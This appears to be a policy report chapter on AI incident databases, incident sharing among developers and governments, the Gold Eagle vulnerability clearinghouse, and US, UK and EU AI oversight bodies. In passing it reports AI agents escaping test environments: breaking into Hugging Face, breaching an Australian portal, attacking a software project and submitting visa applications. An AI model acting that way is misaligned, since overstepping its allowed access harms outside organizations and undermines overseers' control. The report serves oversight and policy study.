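An investigation can explain one incident, but finding out whether the same failure keeps happening requires records of many incidents. Public AI incident records come mainly from news reports. Developers and governments have much better evidence, and they exchange some of it privately.

### The public databases

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting work in late 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database. Companies were repeating one another's mistakes with AI, and nobody kept a shared record of them. A second database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), has a similar purpose but a wider scope. Agarwal and Nene (2025) compare the two in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*.

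| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|
| What it accepts | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation |
| Who can submit | Anyone, with review before publication | Anyone, with review before publication |
| Incidents on 5 May 2024 | 657 | 905 |
| Details that only this database records | People or groups harmed or nearly harmed | Country, industry, technology, purpose and type of harm, among others |
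| Access to the data | Weekly downloads of the database | A public spreadsheet, with data on harms for premium members only |

AIAAIC's total is larger partly because its rules are looser. Its entries include scientific journals publishing papers with AI-generated introductions and OpenAI's use of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. Agarwal and Nene point out that the journal case would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm or a breach of rights. The OECD runs a third database, the AI Incidents Monitor, which did not accept reports from the public at the time of their study.

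Merging the databases would be difficult. The two that Agarwal and Nene compared shared only six kinds of information: an ID number, headline, description, date, developer and deployer (the organization using the system). An analyst could therefore match incidents by company but not compare countries, because only AIAAIC recorded the country.

The OECD has since produced a common reporting framework, which lists the details to record about any incident. According to McGregor, it builds on work by the AI Incident Database and prompted two standards organizations, ETSI and ISO, to start developing their own incident standards. But a common form helps only if people use it, and many patient safety organizations did not use the one for reporting hospital errors.

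### Why the counts follow the news

Like the number of pilots' reports to NASA, the number of new entries in a public database depends on more than how often things go wrong:

entries = incidents × share that journalists cover × share of those that someone submits

Suppose that 10,000 incidents happen in a year, journalists cover 4% of them, and volunteers submit half of those. The database then gains 200 entries. If journalists cover 8% the next year and nothing else changes, it gains 400, although AI systems did no more harm. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real shares.

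The entries come from a narrow range of sources. In the AI Incident Database, Agarwal and Nene found that the leading news sources were all American or European, with The Guardian first at 143 reports. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents, so a change in how much one of them submits could be mistaken for a change in AI safety. In AIAAIC, 47% of incidents concerned the United States alone and only 2% concerned India. This gap may be partly because many AI companies are American, and is probably also partly because of which stories newspapers choose to cover.

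Tesla was the most frequent deployer in the AI Incident Database, with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook and Google. All three are famous and have many users. A small landlord's faulty tenant-screening program is less likely to make the news, and a failure in a developer's internal testing will not appear in the database unless somebody reveals it.

News stories also rarely explain what went wrong technically. Agarwal and Nene found too little detail in either database to judge how severe an incident was or identify its cause.

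### Why companies have not joined

McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expected its reliance on volunteers to be temporary. He hoped companies and governments would each collect incidents and share them through a "federated" network. After eight years, he writes, the network has not formed as he hoped.

He mainly blames liability law. Someone who sues over a defective product has to show harm. A company's internal account of how its AI hurt people could provide that evidence, and a court may order the company to hand it over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the result. After that verdict, lawyers have good reason to tell engineers not to label their documents "incident" reports.

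Companies collect user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". These may contain much of the same information as incident reports without describing it as harm. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability.

That could make one company's product safer, but the company's competitors would learn nothing from it. It could also make it harder for an injured person to prove what happened. The privilege for hospitals' error reports handles this problem better, because it does not cover the patient's medical record.

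McGregor bases the claim about legal protection on several years of consulting with researchers and governments, and cites no survey of companies. The experience of other industries suggests that the claim is right but incomplete, because companies also want something useful in return for their reports. More than half of American general hospitals joined a reporting scheme that came with legal protection, but the government's automated feed of cyber threats lost most of its participants despite similar protection.

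McGregor thinks governments face a different obstacle, because collecting evidence that a powerful company's product hurt someone is politically harder than collecting software security flaws. Governments have long collected such flaws, and most people accept that this helps both companies and the public. He therefore suggests that governments begin with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden the collection later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the full range of incident terms and start with voluntary reporting.

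Starting with security would leave out failures that aren't security breaches, such as a chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes a broader, mandatory federal database, with a separate channel for engineers to report failures anonymously. It also proposes linking incident reports to government registries of AI systems. This could help with the counting problem, because officials would know how many systems of a given type were in use as well as how many had failed.

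### What frontier developers tell one another

The largest developers do share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Under an agreement the members signed in 2025, they exchange three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes:

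- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, meaning flaws in a model that someone could exploit, such as a "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets past its safeguards) or tampering with its training data;
- threats, meaning ways that outsiders try to get into a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as advanced hacking or help with biological weapons.

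The Hugging Face break-in fits this list awkwardly. OpenAI could have told other members about its agents' hacking skills as a capability of concern. But the gap in the test's isolation was a flaw in OpenAI's test setup, not in the model, and the agents' unapproved message board was neither an outside threat nor clearly a vulnerability. The list was made for attacks and dangerous abilities, and has no obvious place for accidents or near misses.

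The forum's presentation at a US government workshop in May 2026 includes no figures on how often members share information or what they have fixed as a result, so outsiders cannot tell from it how active the exchange is. Even for the government's struggling cyber feed, an inspector general published the number of participants.

The forum keeps its exchange separate from the reports that companies must send to governments, and it warns officials against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. The concern is reasonable. If telling a competitor about a strange test result could start a 15-day legal deadline, a company's lawyers would want to review the message first, which would delay the warning. But the forum's members also have to file those reports, so they benefit from keeping the reporting duties narrow.

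Antitrust law may limit the third category more than the others. The antitrust protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 should cover the address of an attacker's server and may cover a jailbreak. It is less likely to cover a warning that an unreleased model can help someone design a pathogen, because that is not a threat to a computer system. Sharing such a warning would also give competitors information about a future product. Members could reduce the risk by describing the danger and leaving out release dates and business plans, but they would be relying on their lawyers' judgment rather than a clear exemption.

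### Exchanges for companies that use AI

The forum's agreement covers only its members, but many of the businesses that encounter failures are the members' customers. MITRE, the nonprofit that manages the airlines' pooled data, launched an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system, and MITRE shares an anonymized account with participating organizations, so a bank can learn from problems another bank had with an outside developer's model.

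Companies in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, voluntarily share information about AI security incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and one another (*JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet*, 2025). A company can submit a report through CISA's encrypted web form, then email its JCDC contact. CISA sorts the report, which may then be analyzed or shared more widely. The playbook mostly explains how to use existing channels for AI security problems, and it creates no new duty to report.

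The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a standing information sharing and analysis center for AI, or AI-ISAC. It would be the first such center for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AI companies could use it to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals, banks and other businesses.

By February 2026 the plan had produced a draft memo. Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, said that officials were considering several options and had no date for opening the center. He told Nextgov (*AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*) that they were looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership and wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did. Andersen worried that a badly designed center would lead companies to set up a rival one.

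In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank ways to improve AI security. The leaders ranked sharing threats and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, but sixth in cost-effectiveness. The lower rank may reflect the difficulty of building an exchange that people trust, compared with producing the list of security tools and guidance that ranked first in cost-effectiveness.

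### Gold Eagle

The government moved much faster on a related project, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities called Gold Eagle. AI models had become so good at finding flaws in software that the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free code could not keep up with the reports. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up the clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing these flaws, and it opened six weeks later.

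The clearinghouse's legal basis is section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). The order put the Treasury secretary in charge, working with the national cyber director, the National Security Agency and CISA. Companies take part voluntarily. According to the White House (2026), the clearinghouse relies on existing authorities and resources.

#### From discovery to patch

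Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to search a free software component and finds a flaw that would let an attacker shut down a water utility's pumps. She can report it through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. On the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, she would enter which product and version she tested and how an attacker could exploit the flaw. She may use a pseudonym.

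Software then checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it. It ranks the report by urgency and passes it to the CERT Coordination Center, the institute's team for handling vulnerabilities, which can contact the component's maintainers. A White House official told reporters that engineers from government and industry would help fix the most important flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

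Once a fix is ready, the participants have to announce it without giving attackers a head start. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* aims to have the agency, the software's maker and the person who found the flaw publish at the same time. A water utility, for example, can then install the patch. If its control system is too old for the patch, it needs advice on another way to protect its pumps.

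CISA scheduled a new version of the platform, VINCE-NT, for September 17 and made it the only route for reporting vulnerabilities to the agency after November 17. The CERT Coordination Center did not explain in its notice how Gold Eagle fits into the new system.

#### What the government has not disclosed

The administration has not named the companies that take part, though Anthropic has said that it would, Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists other gaps in the announcement:

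- how officials choose which software to test;
- how long participants will keep a flaw to themselves before telling everyone else;
- whether a software company that learns of a flaw may warn customers outside the program;
- whether software makers and infrastructure operators have promised to write or install patches.

A long secrecy period gives the water utility time to install a patch before criminals learn about the flaw. But a hospital outside the program remains exposed without knowing it, and a criminal with a similar AI model may find the same flaw independently. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant said that attackers were exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available, so secrecy may not give defenders time to patch first.

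Companies also do not know exactly how well the law protects them. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, advises them to start with the 2015 act and to look to contracts with the program for anything the act does not cover. At the launch, a senior White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed the act. Early coordination would help most with flaws that do not yet have a fix. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said unclear protection could discourage companies from reporting such flaws.

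#### Doubts about its value

Experts disagreed about whether Gold Eagle was needed. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a security executive, who thought private companies were already doing the job well and the government should rebuild CISA instead. The Linux Foundation had started its own coordination program, Akrites, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard had started another, Athena. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements such efforts.

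Katie Moussouris, a longtime specialist in vulnerability disclosure, saw value in removing duplicate reports and sending fixes to everyone affected. But she warned that the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts for a program of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. A central store of unpatched flaws would also attract hackers, who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand separate projects. This is an argument for a more federated design, in which the clearinghouse holds only enough information to recognize duplicates and each software maker keeps the details.

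She also doubted that the Treasury should lead, since researchers had spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and CISA. The administration had a reason for its choice, because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws. Still, the history of NASA's reporting system suggests that whether people report at all can depend on who receives the reports.

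Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline immediately, because without one nobody would know whether the program had helped. A useful baseline would include how long it usually takes to patch a reported flaw and how long it then takes to install the patch. Officials do not appear to have published either figure, or any count of flaws fixed, in the months since the launch.

The government opened Gold Eagle, an exchange for software flaws, in six weeks, while the AI-ISAC was still a draft memo more than six months after the AI Action Plan. Gold Eagle was faster partly because it could use an existing platform. It may also have helped that people who report software flaws usually did not create them, whereas an AI developer that reports its own agent's escape is describing its own failure. The government does not ask for such reports through Gold Eagle. Wiley's lawyers point out that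 active security incidents still go through other channels, so even the break-in at Hugging Face would not belong there.

### What national AI institutes can share

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models, and in November 2024 they formed an international network. The British and American institutes could contribute the most because the main frontier developers operated in their countries and gave them access to models. At the first meeting, members promised to share research, test results and technical tools "as appropriate".

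*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share...* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes two tests for information that would be useful to share: whether it includes a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or misuse one. If the answer to both is no, the information goes to the network by default. A clear yes to either keeps it back, and uncertain cases need individual judgment.

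| Category | What it includes | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, definitions of an AI incident, standards for testing and risk management, testing software | Share with the whole network |
| "Gray area" | Early research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed test methods, test results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers | Keep from the network, but perhaps share with a close ally |

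Detailed test methods are in the middle category because they can be dangerous in themselves. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, testers have to learn how to draw that ability out of it, and a criminal could use the same methods. Test results are more sensitive before a release, when a competitor could learn from them what is coming, than afterward, when anyone can examine the product.

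An institute that shares too much could also lose its own access. If a developer's secrets leaked through the network, the developer might stop cooperating with any institute that could not compel it to. Thurnherr also warns that institutes could all come to rely on the same methods and so make the same mistakes. Some duplicated testing is therefore worthwhile, even though avoiding duplication is one of the main reasons to share.

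In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Information about the incident would fall into several categories. Every institute that tests agents needed to know how the test had gone wrong, and explaining that would reveal few of Anthropic's secrets. The exact prompts and tools that led the model to attack would be in the gray area. The UK institute published its account, so other institutes could read the main lessons without a confidential channel.

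Thurnherr's scheme works less well for incidents at the companies themselves. She would normally withhold detailed reports of cyber incidents because they could show thieves how to steal a model, though she thinks less detailed versions might be safe to share. This makes sense for countries the incident didn't affect. But OpenAI was slow to tell Australia that its agents had breached the country's statistics portal. An affected government needs to know quickly which systems the agents reached and how, even if it never learns how OpenAI trained them. The scheme would be more useful with an exception for directly affected countries.

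Thurnherr expected the categories to need revision as the institutes changed. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's best-known joint work has been testing, including a 2025 exercise in which several institutes tried out ways to evaluate AI agents. This work belongs mostly in Thurnherr's first two categories. It helps institutes measure models in the same way, but it does not give them a routine way to warn one another when a model causes trouble.

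## Government AI task forces in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute started in 2023 as a temporary task force. The United States has since created two AI task forces. TRAINS brought agencies together in 2024 to test models for national security risks. The Super Intelligence Force has coordinated the White House's dealings with AI companies since October 2026.

### Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

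In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a task force on the most capable AI models, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Ministers wanted to repeat the success of the task force that had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Hogarth reported directly to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary, so he could get decisions quickly.

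Hogarth's first problem was a shortage of people who understood the technology. In a progress report that September, he wrote that the department had employed just one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He recruited others from universities and AI companies, and by the end of October he counted a combined 150 years of frontier research experience on the team. The task force also worked with outside groups, including ARC Evals, which later became METR.

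Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, less than five months after Hogarth's appointment. The institute made the task force permanent, keeping its chair, researchers, advisory board and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. The government promised to keep annual funding at the task force's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

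The main change when the task force became a permanent institute was a narrower job. The task force had also been looking for ways to use AI in public services and to strengthen Britain's AI industry. The technology department kept that work, so the people testing models no longer had to promote them as well. The government also made clear that the institute, now an expert laboratory, was not a regulator. It can tell a developer about a dangerous flaw but cannot require a fix, and nobody took on the job of making sure that developers act on its findings.

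Access to models was harder to secure than funding. At the summit, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute any such access. By December, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. The companies had kept their promise about a year late, and the terms of access required their consent.

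Sunak's Conservative government created the institute, and Labour kept it running after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, leaving out bias and freedom of speech.

### TRAINS, the American testing group

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024, and chaired it. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and included the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories.

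No single agency could do this kind of testing well. The institute could get unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, because it had signed testing agreements with them that August. But to find out whether a model could help someone build a radiological weapon, it would need nuclear specialists to write the questions and judge whether the answers were dangerous, and much of what those specialists know is secret. Under TRAINS, the agencies would lend their experts and equipment, design tests together and carry out joint risk assessments.

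TRAINS does not appear to have published any results under its own name. President Trump took office two months after the task force's launch, and his administration later turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The task force survived this change. In May 2026, when the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it described TRAINS as a group of experts from across government who give it regular feedback. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, but outsiders cannot tell how many drew on the task force's members.

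Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of the weapons questions that a model answered well would help people trying to build weapons. But the government could publish the number of joint tests, the agencies involved and the share of serious problems that developers fixed. Without these figures, nobody outside the government can judge how much TRAINS has done beyond holding meetings.

### The White House accord

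The Super Intelligence Force followed a series of failures in testing. Besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and Meta had disclosed its own incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, whatever its abilities. Under the accord, each company that trains or deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

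- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

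The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord created no legal requirements and at first had no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", and under its text the four layers could later become law.

The participants disagreed about how much the accord had settled. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

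All four layers operate inside a company or under contract to it, and the auditor's findings go to the company's board. If auditors at two developers each found agents escaping from tests, neither would have to tell the other or the government. The accord could improve each company's controls without revealing which failures the companies have in common. The regular meetings might reveal them, but a voluntary accord cannot change antitrust law, so the companies' lawyers may limit what they discuss.

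Incomplete coverage is another weakness. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign. Both run large cloud services where other businesses use AI models, so they may see failures that a model's developer does not.

### The Force's leaders and charter

Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

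Trump gave the Force the broad job of coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Stan points out that it has no budget, no statutory authority and no formal place in government.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, 2026. This started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counting from that day, the window closes around February 12, 2027.

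Stan (2026), in *Trump’s AI task force starts work*, describes three main pieces of work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is responsible for a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, covering:

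- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and other uses of AI that could be either helpful or dangerous;
- "model control and accountability", which would presumably include agents that escape from tests.

Asking a separate council for the report makes sense, because officials who negotiate with the companies may find it awkward to publish a harsh judgment of them. But the Force's leaders will probably have to make their main decisions during the few months when the council is writing the report. According to a White House account of the first meeting, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

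### Reporting failures to the Force

The Force's first case came before it had a charter. According to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders responded by warning all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

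That warning came before the government had a system for receiving such reports. To comply, a company needs to know which events to report, whom to tell and how soon. The visa case shows why it is hard to define which events count. If the model filled in the public application form, it did not hack anything, but the State Department still had reason to want to know. A definition limited to security failures would not cover such an event, and neither would Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.

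Companies also have reason to worry about who will read their reports. Ferguson's FTC was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests, as well as METR, the nonprofit that had studied OpenAI's agents. CBS News reported that the FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed the two companies. A developer that reports a failure to the Force therefore informs a group whose vice chair could use the information against it. The FAA's first reporting program for pilots had the same weakness.

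The Force seems to have recognized the problem. It has since urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. If the FTC and other agencies agreed, a developer would get something like the waiver that pilots have. But the Force cannot order an independent agency to give up a case. It also cannot stop state governments or injured people from suing, which may be what companies fear most.

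Michael has also threatened AI companies that do not cooperate. He told an interviewer that the government could use export controls and other executive powers against them, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A company that sells its models abroad would take that seriously. The threat should work best for failures that the government is likely to hear about anyway, as it did with the visa applications. It gives a company much less reason to report an agent that it stopped at the edge of its own network, because no official would find out if the company said nothing.

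As Stan describes it, Michael's system would send warnings to the government. Other developers also need them quickly if their own tests might have the same flaw. The Force could ask an intermediary to pass on the technical details without naming the company, as FS-ISAC does for banks, though other developers might still guess the source.

### The commitments of December 3

On December 3 the Force met the six companies that had signed the accord and agreed on dates with them. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took part in xAI's place. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) quotes the White House's wording.

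| Date | What each company will do | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Voluntary agreement |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Voluntary agreement |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | Voluntary agreement |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Voluntary commitment |
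| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord | Voluntary, and only an aim |

These dates are progress, since the accord had none when the companies signed it nine weeks earlier. They also give journalists and members of Congress something definite to ask about in January, but all five promises are voluntary.

The promises also contain little about the quality of the work. The companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired then may have to wait until the end of January for the standards it will use to judge the controls. Because these standards are "internal", each of the six companies could adopt a different set, and passing an audit at one might mean much less than passing at another.

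Every company could therefore meet all five commitments before the 120-day window closes on February 12 without an auditor having reported any findings. The Force could make the commitments more useful by asking each company to name its auditor, publish its minimum standards and give a date for the first completed audit. It could then keep a public list of what each company had done. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) tracks its members' progress in much the same way, although airlines had first agreed on what each safety measure involved.

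### Who should set the standards

The administration wants industry to take the lead. On the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A week later, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton might let the companies form a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards.

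AI companies have good reasons to be given a large part in setting safety standards. Their engineers see new models months before anyone else and know which tests have stopped being informative. A legislature might take two years to define a dangerous ability, and the definition could be out of date by then. Companies could revise a shared standard after each serious incident. Detailed rules can also favor the largest developers, which can afford the lawyers and staff to comply with them.

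These are better arguments for letting companies help write standards than for letting them decide alone. A developer racing its competitors to release a model has a reason to prefer tests the model will pass. The NTSB draws on aircraft makers' expertise without giving them a vote on its conclusions.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, seeks a middle course. He thinks self-regulation can work but that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves. He expects that the companies, if left alone, would measure whether AI can improve itself, how much it could help with cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and how well people can control it. Intelligence officials might care more about whether a model can work out classified information,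 and civil society groups about whether it leaks personal information or harms children.

To make any self-regulatory body more legitimate, Nguyen advises giving a formal role to banks and healthcare companies that use frontier models, government laboratories, and public interest groups. They would join as a separate class of member and advise on the standards. If the developers rejected their advice, these members could object publicly or take the matter to an official chosen by the Force. Allies, including the UK AI Security Institute, would have a forum for their comments.

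Nguyen compares the Force to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and that Clayton oversaw when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen attributes the Authority's legitimacy to its thousands of member firms and to directors who represent the public, which together make it hard for a few large companies to control. A body with six core members would lack the protection of a large membership, so its outside representatives would matter more. Under Nguyen's plan, however, they could only advise. The right to complain to an official is useful only if that official can overrule the companies, and the Force has no legal power to overrule them.

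The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that the Force and the industry body jointly write procedures for notifying the government of major incidents that affect national security or cybersecurity. Its examples are OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and attacks by OpenAI's agents on other institutions around the world. Agreeing on these procedures beforehand might have spared Australia its long wait for news of a breach. It would also be fairer to companies than a warning against "delayed notification" that does not define delay. But major incidents are the ones governments are most likely to discover without being told. Developers would still need a confidential channel for reporting near misses and a reason to use it.

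### Can a 120-day group be a standing body?

The most obvious objection to the Force is that it is temporary. A standing task force has to check, often for years, whether its members have done what they promised. The Force has 120 days to answer its main questions and no staff budget, and its four leaders all have other demanding jobs. It did not consider new rules at its first meeting.

Its defenders could reply that Britain's task force was temporary too. The three groups compare as follows:

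| | Frontier AI Taskforce | TRAINS | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Safety research and testing, public-sector AI and British industry | Joint tests for national security risks | Coordination with AI companies and the public |
| Budget | £100 million | Agencies lend their own resources | None |
| Staff | Its own researchers | Specialists from member agencies | Senior officials with other jobs |
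| Access to models | Voluntary, and slow to arrive | Through the host institute's agreements with developers | None of its own; depends on what companies report |
| Public reporting | Two progress reports in its first five months | No known reports of its own | Statements to the press; a risk report commissioned |
| Change of government | Its successor survived one in 2024 | Survived one in 2025 | Not yet tested |

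Britain's task force had researchers, equipment and money to hand over when it became an institute. TRAINS had fewer resources of its own, but it belonged to an institute that already had staff and agreements with developers, and a new administration found that institute useful enough to keep under another name. If the Super Intelligence Force stopped meeting in February, it would leave an accord, a list of dates and perhaps a partly built reporting system, with no office responsible for them.

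The Force has an advantage over TRAINS and the British institute because its leaders speak for the president and have powers of their own through the agencies they run. Seven weeks after adopting the charter, they had persuaded six rival companies to accept common deadlines, which neither of the other two bodies had the authority to demand. But this influence depends on Trump's continued interest, and a later president could end the Force without asking Congress.

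Members of Congress have proposed something more durable, a regulator in the Commerce Department that would arrange tests of advanced models and could block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals to create one: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Such a regulator could enforce the promises companies have made under the accord, but it would be a poor recipient for confidential reports of near misses, for the same reason that the FTC is.

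Even without a new law, the Force could decide before February 12 who will take over its work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a plausible choice to follow up on the commitments, because it has technical staff, agreements with several of the signatories and, through TRAINS, contacts in the agencies that would have to respond to a serious incident. It would need money for the extra work and permission to publish which companies had kept their commitments.

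## Expert advisory boards for AI

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has asked an outside council for a report on AI risk, but it does not have to follow the council's advice. Other AI advisory boards differ widely in what they can see, whom they advise and what must happen after they give advice. EU law sets all three for a panel of 60 experts, which can formally warn the EU's AI regulator about a dangerous model.

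### The EU's scientific panel

Under the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission selects up to 60 members through an open call, for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries gets at least one seat if a qualified person applies, and no more than three.

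The call for members of the scientific panel opened in June 2025, and the Commission appointed them on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's warnings as a stopgap for monitoring models from August 2025 until the AI Office gained its full powers a year later, but the panel had no members for the first ten of those twelve months.

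During their term, members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one if the contract could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any interest that might compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. According to the European Commission, most members work at universities.

These rules allow members whose employers deal with AI companies. The panel includes Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in for METR, and Charlotte Stix, whom the latest International AI Safety Report lists as working at Apollo Research. Both organizations are among OpenAI's outside assessors. If the Commission excluded all such people, the panel would lose some of the few outsiders who have studied a frontier developer's systems closely. Instead, the Commission considers possible conflicts of interest when it assigns members to a task, so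 it could keep Wijk and Stix off a task that concerned OpenAI.

### What a qualified alert triggers

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. It can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission may then designate the model as having systemic risk, which requires its provider to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

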